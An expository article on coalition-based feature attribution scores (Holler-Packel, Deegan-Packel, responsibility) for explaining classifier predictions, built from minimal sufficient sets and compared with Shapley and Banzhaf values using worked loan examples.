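# Coalition-based feature attribution scores and their counterintuitive rankings

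## What does it mean for a set of features to explain a prediction?

Coalition-based feature attribution scores rank the inputs of a machine-learning model by their importance to a single prediction. Each input's score is calculated from all the sets whose inputs together guarantee the prediction. Game theorists devised the formulas to measure the voting power of committee members. Some of the rankings look wrong at first because they place an input that seems clearly stronger below a weaker one. To judge whether such a ranking is a mistake, we need to understand the sets behind it.

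A classifier is a function that takes values for a fixed list of features (such as an applicant's age or the brightness of a pixel) and returns a class, such as "accept" or "reject". An instance is one particular input together with its class. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes two ways to explain an instance. Feature selection picks a set of features to answer the question "Why this prediction?". Feature attribution gives every feature a number for its relative importance, and its best-known tool is SHAP. Coalition-based scores are a form of feature attribution, but they are computed from the results of feature selection.

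### Sufficient sets

Write f for the classifier and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) for the feature values of the instance. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features do:

for every input x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(a).

A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so we can check whether the set is minimal by removing each feature on its own. The set of all features is trivially sufficient, so every prediction has at least one minimal sufficient set.

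"Abductive explanation" is the most common term for a minimal sufficient set, though "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" mean the same thing. A "weak abductive explanation" is a sufficient set that need not be minimal. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the idea as "selected things being equal", meaning that a few chosen features are held fixed while everything else can vary.

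A loan rule from Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, makes this concrete. The lender looks at four features and accepts an application if

(Age > 20 and Purpose = education) or Credit > 700 or Bank > 50,000.

The applicant is 30, wants the money for her education, and has a credit score of 750 and a bank balance of 60,000. She meets every condition and gets the loan. If her credit score stays at 750, she meets the second condition and is accepted regardless of the other features, so {Credit} is sufficient. The same is true of {Bank}. Age alone is not sufficient, because a 30-year-old who wants a car and has a credit score of 600 and 1,000 in the bank would be rejected. Purpose alone is not sufficient either, because a 19-year-old student with poor credit and no savings would also be rejected. Age and Purpose together are sufficient,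 so the minimal sufficient sets are {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}.

Four features form 16 possible sets, including the empty set, and 13 of these are sufficient here. {Age, Credit} is sufficient but not minimal, because Credit alone is sufficient.

A set of features that explains a prediction is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing the explanation, so minimal sets can differ in size. {Age, Purpose} and {Credit} are both minimal, though the first has two features and the second has one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which deals with linear models that may decline to classify, calls the explanations with the fewest features "minimum-size". The distinction matters because some scores count every minimal set and treat large and small ones differently.

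The phrase "whatever the other features do" also covers combinations of values that never occur. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives an example with one feature for gender and another for pregnancy, where the plain definition requires checking the case of a pregnant man. A decision that holds for all women also holds for pregnant women, so an explanation that cites pregnancy adds nothing to one that cites gender. Ignoring such dependencies can produce superfluous explanations, in bad cases exponentially many.

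### Contrastive sets

The applicant might instead ask which changes would have led to a refusal. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats the answer to this "Why not?" question as a second type of explanation. A minimal contrastive set is a set of features that can alter the prediction if they change while all others stay fixed, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. At least one change to these features must alter the prediction, but not every change needs to. Credit can therefore belong to a contrastive set even though raising the score from 750 to 800 does not alter the prediction.

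The applicant's acceptance becomes a rejection only if all three conditions fail. Her credit score and bank balance must both drop, and either her age or her purpose must change. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}.

Each of these two families of sets determines the other. A hitting set of a family is a set that shares at least one element with every member of the family, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. They adapted a result from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

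A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If S shares no feature with some contrastive set C, then changing only features in C can change the prediction while all of S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on S but gets a different class. The features on which the two inputs differ contain a minimal contrastive set, and none of them lies in S. Removing the redundant features from a sufficient set gives a minimal one.

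In the loan example, {Credit} and {Bank} each hit both contrastive sets. Age hits only the first and Purpose only the second, so without Credit or Bank, both are needed. The three minimal sufficient sets are therefore {Credit}, {Bank} and {Age, Purpose}.

A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set. By the duality, the same features appear in the contrastive sets, so either family can be used to check relevance. All four features are relevant to the loan decision.

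Relevance depends on the instance, however, so a feature can matter to the model in general without being relevant to a given prediction. In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues use a classifier with three on/off features that outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds. At the input (1, 0, 0) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is {2, 3}, because when x₂ and x₃ are both off, the output is 0 whatever the value of x₁. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, although it occurs in the formula. At (1, 1, 0) the output is 1 and the only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2}, so feature 1 is relevant.

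### One set is too little, all of them too many

Suppose the lender gives the applicant a single explanation, {Age, Purpose}. She learns that her age and purpose were enough to get her the loan. Biradar and colleagues point out that she can infer nothing else. She cannot tell whether her credit score played any role, or whether it mattered more than her age. They think it arguably did, since a good credit score is enough on its own, but nobody could work that out from this one set.

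The set she receives may also depend on the order in which the software tests the features. A common greedy method starts with all the features and goes through them one by one, dropping each if the rest still explain the prediction. It ends at {Age, Purpose} if it tries Credit and Bank first, but at {Bank} if it tries Age, then Purpose, then Credit.

We could easily show her all three sets here, but that remedy does not work in general, because a prediction can have too many minimal sufficient sets to list. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) trained decision trees on 90 standard datasets and counted the minimal sufficient sets of individual predictions. (They call these "sufficient reasons", and keep "minimal sufficient reason" for the ones with the fewest features.) Many people regard decision trees as among the most readable models,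 yet the prediction for one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient sets. The researchers plotted two of these sets side by side, and the two differed in many pixels.

The medians per prediction for four of the datasets show how much the problem varies. The features here are the yes/no conditions that the tree-learning algorithm made from the original columns.

| Dataset | Features in every minimal sufficient set | Relevant features | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
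|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (criminal defendants) | 3 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 6 | 60 | 10,387 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 against 9 | 9 | 91 | 7,392,384 | 61 |
| Loans | 8 | 226 | about 459 trillion | 157 |

Audemard and colleagues attribute the enormous counts to the gap between the first two columns of numbers, which shows that few features are indispensable and many can replace one another. There are far fewer contrastive sets, at least for decision trees. Someone could perhaps read 157 of them, but they answer a different question.

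A coarser choice of features may help. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) replaces pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Here, a set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts the researchers erase from the model's internal representation of the image. They count the minimal sufficient sets across many images that the model treats alike, and find that a few short sets account for a large majority of those images. This suggests that such sets can help describe a model's general behavior, but it is weaker evidence about single predictions, since a set that recurs across images may be just one of many minimal sufficient sets for each image.

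Most predictions therefore need a summary of the whole family of sets, and a score for each feature is a natural one. Computing the family can also require a lot of computation.

### Features as voters

Voting theorists faced a similar problem much earlier. They wanted a single number for each committee member's power, even though many different coalitions could pass a motion. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) spell out the correspondence in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*. Features are the voters, and a set of fixed features is a coalition, which wins if the set is sufficient for the prediction.

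A minimal sufficient set corresponds to a minimal winning coalition, which would lose if any member left. A minimal contrastive set corresponds to a minimal blocking group, whose members can together defeat a motion that everyone else supports.

The loan decision can be described as a weighted vote in which Credit and Bank have two votes each, Age and Purpose have one each, and two votes are needed to pass. The winning coalitions are exactly the 13 sufficient sets. The weights are only a convenient description, since the lender's rule contains none, and for some classifiers no weights would reproduce the sufficient sets. The votes also depend on the instance. For an applicant with the same finances who wants a car, Age and Purpose would have no votes.

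In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed that a legislator's power depends on the chance of being "critical to the success of a winning coalition". Similarly, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues treat a feature as important to the extent that it is likely to be critical to the sufficiency of a set. Different ways of counting the sets in which a feature is critical give different scores.

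### The Shapley value

Shapley and Shubik's measure is a special case of the Shapley value, which Shapley had introduced a year earlier for a much wider class of games. The general version uses a characteristic function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of players. In economic applications, v(S) is the amount the members of S can be sure of earning together. In a committee, v(S) can be 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one.

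Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a reading of the value that is easier to remember than the formula. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player, on arrival, adds something to the worth of the group already present (possibly nothing, possibly a negative amount). The player's Shapley value is the average of that addition over all orders. For n players, this comes to

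Sh(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of players that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first bracket is the probability that the players who arrive before i are exactly those in S: they can come in |S|! different orders, the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether.

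One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a matching pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. One player has a left glove and two players have a right glove each, so there are six possible orders of arrival. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she comes first, so she adds a dollar in four of the six orders and her value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only by arriving after her and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/6.

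The three values add up to the dollar that the whole group can earn, a property Shapley calls efficiency. He proved in 1953 that only his value combines efficiency with symmetry (players in equivalent positions get equal amounts), additivity (a player's value in two games added together is the sum of the values in each) and the condition that a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero. Without that last condition, an equal split of the total among all players would also qualify.

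That uniqueness holds for a given characteristic function. As Létoffé and colleagues note in their 2026 overview, a different characteristic function yields different Shapley values, so anyone applying the formula to a classifier's features must first decide what value to assign to each set of features.

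## How do the scores turn these sets into a number for each feature?

Three other scores don't require that decision. They use the minimal sufficient sets to give each feature a number that depends on how many of the sets contain it, how small those sets are, or both. M is the family of all minimal sufficient sets of an instance, and Mᵢ is the family of those that contain feature i. |M| and |Mᵢ| are the numbers of sets in the two families, and |S| is again the size of a set S.

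### The three formulas

The Holler-Packel score is a plain count:

HP(i) = |Mᵢ|.

A feature scores highly if it appears in many minimal sufficient sets, and the size of the sets makes no difference.

The Deegan-Packel score counts the same sets but gives each a weight of one over its size:

DP(i) = Σ 1/|S|, summed over all S in Mᵢ.

Membership of a two-feature set adds 1/2 to the score and membership of a ten-feature set adds 1/10, so it takes five of the larger sets to match one of the smaller. (Both scores belong to a wider family, the weighted sums of minimal supports, in which a set's contribution depends only on its size.)

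The responsibility score looks at a single set, the smallest one that contains the feature:

R(i) = 1/|S|, where S is the smallest set in Mᵢ, or 0 if Mᵢ is empty.

A feature that is sufficient on its own gets a score of 1. Adding another set that contains a feature changes the feature's score only if the new set is smaller than the smallest one already containing it.

The minimal sufficient sets for the successful loan applicant were {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. Each of the four features is in exactly one set, so the Holler-Packel score gives 1 to all of them. Age therefore ties with Credit, although Credit alone secures the loan and Age alone does not. Deegan-Packel and responsibility both give 1/2 to Age and Purpose and 1 to Credit and Bank. These two scores agree here only because no feature is in more than one set, so adding up a feature's weights gives the same result as taking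 the largest.

Biradar and colleagues give a second loan example in which the two come apart. This lender accepts an application if

(Age < 20 and Purpose = education) or (Age > 30 and Purpose = real estate and Credit > 700) or (Credit > 700 and Bank > 300,000) or (Age > 25 and Bank > 1,000,000).

The applicant is 22, wants to buy real estate, has a credit score of 0 and has 50,000 in the bank. He is rejected. His age rules out every condition except the third, and either his credit score or his bank balance rules out the third, so {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank} are each sufficient for the rejection. If his age can vary, all three other features are needed to rule out the four conditions, which gives a third sufficient set, {Purpose, Credit, Bank}.

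| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Credit | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Bank | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only Deegan-Packel puts Age ahead of Credit and Bank. All three features are in two sets, but both of Age's sets have two members, while Credit and Bank each have one set of two and one of three. Biradar and colleagues do not argue for any of the three scores over the others. (Their own table shows the first two columns divided by eight, which leaves the order as it is.)

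They then change the lender's rule to

(Age < 20 and Bank > 25,000) or (Bank > 100,000 and Credit > 700).

The same applicant is still rejected, but the three-feature set is gone, leaving only {Age, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. Bank's Holler-Packel score falls from 2 to 1, and its Deegan-Packel score falls from 5/6 to 1/2. Its responsibility stays at 1/2 because its smallest set, {Age, Bank}, remains. Anyone using responsibility to compare two versions of a model would miss this change in Bank's role.

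### Counts, shares and totals

Authors scale the two counting scores in different ways, and the differences matter. Dividing a feature's Holler-Packel count by |M| gives the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature. Dividing each feature's Deegan-Packel score by |M| gives numbers that always add up to 1 across all features, because each set S contributes 1/|S| to each of its |S| members, or 1 in total. For the successful applicant, the versions compare as follows.

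| Feature | Holler-Packel, count | Holler-Packel, share of sets | Deegan-Packel, raw | Deegan-Packel, normalised | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Credit | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Bank | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4/3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The Holler-Packel shares add up to the average size of the sets, here 4/3. Voting theorists usually want a total of 1, so they divide by the sum of all the counts instead, as Napel (2017) does in *Voting Power*. That would give each feature in the loan example 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues include the division by |M| in their definitions of both counting scores, but not in their definition of responsibility.

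For a single prediction, every feature's score is divided by the same number, so the division does not change the ranking. It does affect comparisons between predictions or between models.

### Spoils and public goods

Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, is the first person known to have measured voting power. He worried that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, conclude from his 1788 pamphlet that he was in effect counting the minimal winning coalitions each state belonged to, which is the Holler-Packel score.

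In *A new index of power for simple n-person games*, Deegan and Packel (1978) proposed an alternative to the two established measures of power, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices. They assumed that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all are equally likely, and that the members of the winning coalition split a fixed prize equally. A voter's power, the normalised Deegan-Packel score, is the share of the prize that the voter can expect.

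The political scientist William Riker gave the reason for leaving out larger coalitions. If a coalition can win without one of its members, the others have a motive to expel that member so they don't have to share the prize with someone they don't need. An equal split fits this reasoning because every member of a minimal winning coalition can bring it down by leaving, so no member has an obviously stronger claim than another (although one with better offers elsewhere could presumably hold out for more). Felsenthal and Machover accept that Riker's argument is relevant, but find no argument "even remotely convincing" for equal probabilities or equal shares.

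The prize is also a little unclear. *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils* (Deegan and Packel, 1983), a later version of the work, is about committees and legislatures whose players want to bring about change and are motivated more by power and authority than by money. Authority may be harder to divide equally than money.

Freixas and Pons describe the three assumptions as answers to the questions of how likely each coalition is and how its members share the benefits. They show that other answers lead to many other power indices. Packel and Deegan (1978) had already generalised the probabilities in *An Axiomatized Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*. They also added a parallel family of indices based on minimal blocking coalitions, the counterpart of minimal contrastive sets.

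The economist Manfred Holler answered the question about sharing differently. In 1978 he had used the plain count to compare the calculated power of Finland's parties with their participation in government between 1948 and 1978. Holler (2019) writes in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index* that he and Deegan and Packel did not know of each other's work, and that he had no theory of public goods at the time. He had doubts about the count because it gave some larger parties less power than smaller ones.

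Holler set out the theory in a 1982 paper, prompted by an objection from the political philosopher Brian Barry. Barry had pointed out that public policy is a public good, or a public bad. If a parliament brings back the death penalty, everyone who favours it is pleased, whichever way they voted. One person's satisfaction takes nothing away from another's, so there is nothing to divide. Holler therefore gave each member of a minimal winning coalition credit for the whole prize, a weight of 1, where Deegan and Packel had given each a fraction of it, 1/|S|. He called the result the public good index. Its other name comes from a 1983 paper in which Holler and Packel gave the index an axiomatic basis (Kurz 2021, *The Public Good index for games with several levels of approval*).

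This change removes the original reason for ignoring larger coalitions, because members who do not have to share the prize lose nothing by tolerating a freeloader. Felsenthal and Machover raise roughly this objection, saying that Holler gives no reasonable explanation for admitting only minimal coalitions. Holler replies that coalitions with surplus members do form, but through luck, tradition or similar preferences, which a measure of power should leave out. *Pathology or Revelation?* (Holler, 2011) also connects the index to a philosophical account of causation in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

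Biradar and colleagues named the responsibility score after the degree of responsibility, a measure of causal strength that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004).

### Do the voting arguments apply to features?

The ideas of dividing spoils and sharing a public good don't directly justify scoring features this way, because features don't bargain and a prediction isn't a prize. Napel mentions an interpretation of the Deegan-Packel index that doesn't involve a prize, in which each minimal winning coalition is equally likely and each of its members is equally likely to decide on the group's behalf. For features, this becomes a two-stage lottery that picks one of the minimal sufficient sets at random, then picks one feature from that set at random. The normalised Deegan-Packel score is the chance of picking feature i, and the Holler-Packel share is the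 chance that the set picked in the first stage contains i.

The equal chances are still an assumption, and they do not match what explanation software does. Suppose the greedy method tries to drop the four loan features one by one in random order. One time in six, it tries Credit and Bank first and so ends at {Age, Purpose}. It ends at {Credit} five times in twelve and at {Bank} just as often. A user who ran the software many times would see Age in a sixth of the explanations, while its Holler-Packel share is a third.

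Holler's appeal to causation carries over better. Each feature in a minimal sufficient set is necessary for that set to be sufficient, which seems a fair account of what it means to contribute to the prediction. But it does not follow that only minimal sets should count. {Age, Credit} is sufficient but would not be without Credit, so Credit is critical to it even though Age is superfluous. The Banzhaf index counts every such case. In the loan example, Credit is critical to three sufficient sets and Age to only one, so the Banzhaf index ranks Credit above Age, while the Holler-Packel score ties them. Counting only minimal sets needs a further reason, such as the view that a set with a superfluous member is not a proper explanation.

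### Two groups arrive at the same scores

Two research groups brought these formulas to machine learning in 2023. Both built on work by Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who had criticised the use of Shapley values in explanations and suggested aggregating minimal sufficient sets instead, but did not say how.

The most direct score is formal feature attribution, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) defined in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* as the proportion of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature. They thought that even non-experts would understand such a percentage. One of their examples is a small model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. It adds the outputs of three decision trees and predicts the lower income if the sum is negative. The person in the example has a bachelor's degree, works at most 40 hours a week and is separated.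 Fixing the degree and the hours guarantees the lower-income prediction, because the sum is then at most −0.001 whatever values the other features take. Fixing the degree and the marital status also guarantees it, and there are no other minimal sufficient sets. Education therefore gets a score of 1, and hours and marital status get 1/2 each.

Yu and colleagues anticipated the objection that this ignores the size of the sets. A feature that appears in many sets of two should arguably count for more than one that appears in equally many sets of ten. They therefore proposed a weighted version, in which each set counts for 1 divided by its size. In the income example, the weighted version gives education 1/2 and the other two features 1/4 each.

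The two attributions are the Holler-Packel share and the normalised Deegan-Packel score. Biradar and colleagues, who started from the voting literature, point out this match and say in a footnote that they did their work independently and at the same time but waited to make it public. An earlier paper, from 2020, used the plain count as a rule of thumb and called it the "hit rate".

Two groups reached the same formulas, which suggests that these are natural ways to summarise a family of sets. This is weak evidence that the formulas are good, because most people would try counting first, and Yu and colleagues focused on how well the scores perform in practice without offering a deeper justification.

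### The axioms

Biradar and colleagues looked for that justification in axioms. They list conditions that a reasonable score should meet and prove that only one formula meets them all, much as Shapley had done for his value. The scores in question may use nothing except the minimal sufficient sets. Four of the conditions are:

- Symmetry: reordering the features does not change the score that any of them gets.
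- Null feature: a feature that is in no minimal sufficient set gets 0.
- Minimal monotonicity: take the same feature in two explanation problems, which may involve different inputs and different models. If every minimal sufficient set that contains the feature in the first problem is also a minimal sufficient set in the second, the feature's score in the second problem is at least as high. If the sets that contain it are the same in both, so is its score.
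- Efficiency: the scores of all the features add up to a specified total, which may depend on the model and the instance.

Minimal monotonicity applies only if a feature keeps all its old sets from one problem to the next. It does not require a feature in five sets to get more than a feature in four, or even the same feature to get more in a problem where it has five sets than in one where it has four. Deegan-Packel can therefore satisfy it while letting one small set outweigh several large ones.

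The theorems for the two counting scores differ only in what the features' scores must add up to. If they must add up to the combined size of all the minimal sufficient sets (4 for the successful loan applicant), the Holler-Packel count is the only score that satisfies the four axioms. If they must add up to the number of sets (3 for the same applicant), the Deegan-Packel score is the only one.

The proof for Deegan-Packel starts with a problem that has a single minimal sufficient set T. Features outside T get 0 by the null feature axiom. The features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores. These scores must add up to 1, so each feature in T gets 1/|T|, which matches the formula.

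Suppose the result holds for all problems with fewer than m sets, and take a problem with m sets and a feature i that is in some of them but not all. There is another problem whose minimal sufficient sets are exactly the sets that contain i. In one such problem, every feature is on or off, the classifier outputs 1 when all the features of at least one of these sets are on, and the input being explained has every feature on. This second problem has fewer than m sets, so by assumption i gets its Deegan-Packel score there. The sets that contain i are the same in both problems, so by minimal monotonicity i gets the same score in the original one.

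Any remaining features are in all m sets. Swapping two of them changes nothing, so their scores are equal, and the fixed total determines those scores.

In the loan example, Credit's only set is {Credit}. If that were the only set in the problem, Credit would get 1, so it must get 1 here. Age's only set is {Age, Purpose}, and Age would get 1/2 if that were the only set, so it gets 1/2 here. The proof for Holler-Packel differs only at the start, where the scores for a single set T must add up to |T| and each member gets 1. Napel describes a similar plan for the uniqueness proofs of the older voting indices, which also start with games that have one minimal winning coalition and then extend the result to other games.

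So the choice of total alone determines which of the two scores results. Someone might want to give each explanation one unit to divide among its members before having seen the Deegan-Packel formula. The Holler-Packel total is harder to motivate in advance, since it is just the sum of the Holler-Packel counts. Biradar and colleagues say that their theorem justifies the old hit rate. I read the axioms as conditions one might hold independently, and on that reading the theorem justifies the hit rate only for people who already want the Holler-Packel total.

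*The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) gives another way to characterise the unnormalised count. It uses the number of minimal winning coalitions in the whole game, and a player's score is the amount by which this number drops when the player leaves. If Credit may not be held fixed, two of the three explanations for the loan remain, so Credit's score is 1.

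Responsibility needs different axioms because it doesn't use most of the sets. Biradar and colleagues keep symmetry and null feature and replace the other two with three new conditions. Minimum size monotonicity makes a feature's score depend only on the smallest set that contains it, and a smaller set must give a score at least as high. Unit efficiency gives a score of 1 to a feature whose only set contains just that feature. Contraction requires that when several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature scores no more than they did together, and exactly the same if they form a minimal sufficient set and none of them is in a smaller one.

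The fraction comes from contraction. Suppose {Age, Purpose} is the only minimal sufficient set, and we merge the two features into one called Profile. Profile is now sufficient alone, so it scores 1. Contraction then requires the original scores of Age and Purpose to add up to 1, and symmetry makes them equal, so each is 1/2. Minimum size monotonicity gives Age the same score in every problem where the smallest minimal sufficient set containing it has two members. Responsibility is the only score that satisfies all five conditions.

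### Why the scores cannot always add up to 1

People often want importance scores to add up to 1 so they can read them as percentages. Biradar and colleagues prove that no score based only on minimal sufficient sets can add up to 1 while also satisfying symmetry, null feature and minimal monotonicity.

Their proof uses four features. If {1, 2} is the only minimal sufficient set, features 1 and 2 must get 1/2 each. A second problem has two minimal sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Features 1 and 2 belong to the same minimal sufficient sets as before, so they still get 1/2 each. By the same argument, features 3 and 4 also get 1/2 each, and the total is 2.

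The normalised Deegan-Packel score adds up to 1, so it must break one of the other axioms, and it breaks minimal monotonicity. Suppose the first lender also records whether applicants have a permanent job, but ignores the answer. The successful applicant has a permanent job, and her minimal sufficient sets are still {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. The lender then starts accepting anyone with a permanent job, which adds a fourth set, {Employment}.

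| Feature | Deegan-Packel, raw: before | after | Deegan-Packel, normalised: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Purpose | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Credit | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Employment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Credit's normalised score falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although a credit score of 750 still secures the loan. Its Holler-Packel share falls by the same amount. The raw scores and responsibility do not change.

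A feature's normalised score can fall even when the feature gains sets. Felsenthal and Machover describe a four-member committee that needs three votes to pass a motion. Three members have one vote each, and the fourth has none. If the fourth member also gets a vote, the chance that a given one of the original three is decisive rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but that member's share of the total power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to infer a loss of power from the smaller share. The Deegan-Packel score behaves the same way here. Each original voter goes from one minimal winning coalition to three, so the raw score rises from 1/3 to 1, while the normalised score falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

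Both versions are valid. The raw score measures a feature's contribution, and the normalised score measures that contribution relative to those of the other features. We can reasonably say that Credit matters relatively less once there is another way to get the loan. But a lower normalised score for one model or applicant than for another does not show that the feature itself is less effective.

The Shapley values in a voting game can total 1 because they satisfy a different monotonicity condition, which concerns what a player adds to every possible coalition. Once a permanent job is enough for the loan, Credit adds nothing to a set that already contains Employment. Credit's contributions have therefore changed, so its Shapley value may fall without violating the condition.

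### Two properties with one name

Létoffé and colleagues also list "minimal monotonicity" among the properties a score should have. They credit it to Biradar and colleagues, but their own version compares two features within one problem. If every minimal sufficient set that contains feature i also contains feature j, then i must not score higher than j. For the rejected applicant, Purpose is only in {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, and Bank is in that set and one other, so Purpose must not score higher than Bank.

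The normalised scores satisfy this version. The raw scores do, and dividing both features' scores by the same number cannot reverse their order.

The condition within one problem is the weaker one, since it follows from the other condition and symmetry. Suppose every set that contains i also contains j, and swap the two features. In the new problem j has exactly the sets that i had, and by symmetry it gets i's original score. Those sets were all among j's original sets, so by the stronger condition j's original score was at least as high. The normalised Deegan-Packel score shows that the weaker condition does not imply the stronger one. It never ranks Purpose above Bank for the rejected applicant, but it lowers Credit from 1/3 to 1/4 when the other lender starts to consider employment.

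## How are these scores related to Shapley values?

Shapley's formula works with any characteristic function, which assigns a value to each set of features. Comparing "the Shapley value" with the Deegan-Packel or Holler-Packel score therefore means little unless that function is specified. SHAP uses the model's expected output with the features in the set held fixed. Two other characteristic functions depend only on which sets are sufficient. One gives a new score, and the other gives the Deegan-Packel score.

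### The sufficiency game

In the sufficiency game, a set of features has value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Suppose we fix the features one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value in this game is the probability that fixing it first makes the set of fixed features sufficient.

For the successful loan applicant, adding Credit makes the set of features sufficient if the features before it in the ordering are not already sufficient. This happens when no feature comes before Credit (probability 1/4), when only Age does (1/12), or when only Purpose does (1/12). Credit's value is the sum, 5/12, and Bank's is the same. Adding Age makes the set sufficient only if Purpose is the one feature before it, so Age's value is 1/12, as is Purpose's.

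The Banzhaf value does not use a random order and gives every set the same weight. It is the number of sets that become sufficient when feature i is added, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of sets without i. With four loan features, each feature can be added to eight sets. Adding Credit makes three sets sufficient and adding Age makes one, so their Banzhaf values are 3/8 and 1/8.

Both measures count every sufficient set in which a feature is critical, whether or not the set is minimal. Credit is critical in three sufficient sets. Two of them, {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Credit}, are not minimal, so the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores exclude them.

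In the sufficiency game, the Shapley value does aggregate minimal sufficient sets, at least indirectly, although Biradar and colleagues remark that it does not. A set is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient set, so the minimal sets determine the whole game and its Shapley values. Because these values always total 1, Biradar and colleagues' impossibility theorem implies that they must violate minimal monotonicity. For example, when the lender starts to accept anyone with a permanent job, Credit's Shapley value falls from 5/12 to 3/10, although {Credit} is still the only minimal sufficient set that contains it.

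(The Banzhaf values of the four loan features also total 1, but only by coincidence. With the permanent job as a further route to the loan, they total 11/16.)

### A game that gives the Deegan-Packel score

Now suppose the value of a set of features is the number of minimal sufficient sets it contains. {Age, Credit} has value 1, {Age, Purpose, Credit} has value 2, and the set of all four loan features has value 3.

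This counting game is a sum of simpler games, one for each minimal sufficient set M. In the simple game for M, known as a unanimity game, a set is worth 1 if it contains all of M and 0 otherwise. Only the last member of M to arrive adds anything, and each member is equally likely to be last. The members of M therefore get 1/|M| each, and all other features get 0. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's value in the counting game is the sum of its values in the unanimity games:

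Sh(i) = Σ 1/|M|, summed over all minimal sufficient sets M that contain i.

This is the raw Deegan-Packel score. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) prove the same result for database queries and credit it essentially to Hunter and Konieczny's 2010 work on measuring how inconsistent a collection of statements is.

A small change to the game produces the Holler-Packel score. If each minimal sufficient set M contributes |M| instead of 1 to the worth, its members share |M| equally and get 1 each. A feature's total is then the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain it.

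| Feature | Sufficiency game, Shapley | Sufficiency game, Banzhaf | Counting game, Shapley (Deegan-Packel) | Size-weighted counting game, Shapley (Holler-Packel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 5/12 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | 5/12 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Purpose | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Credit's score is five times Age's in the first column, three times in the second, twice in the third, and equal to it in the last.

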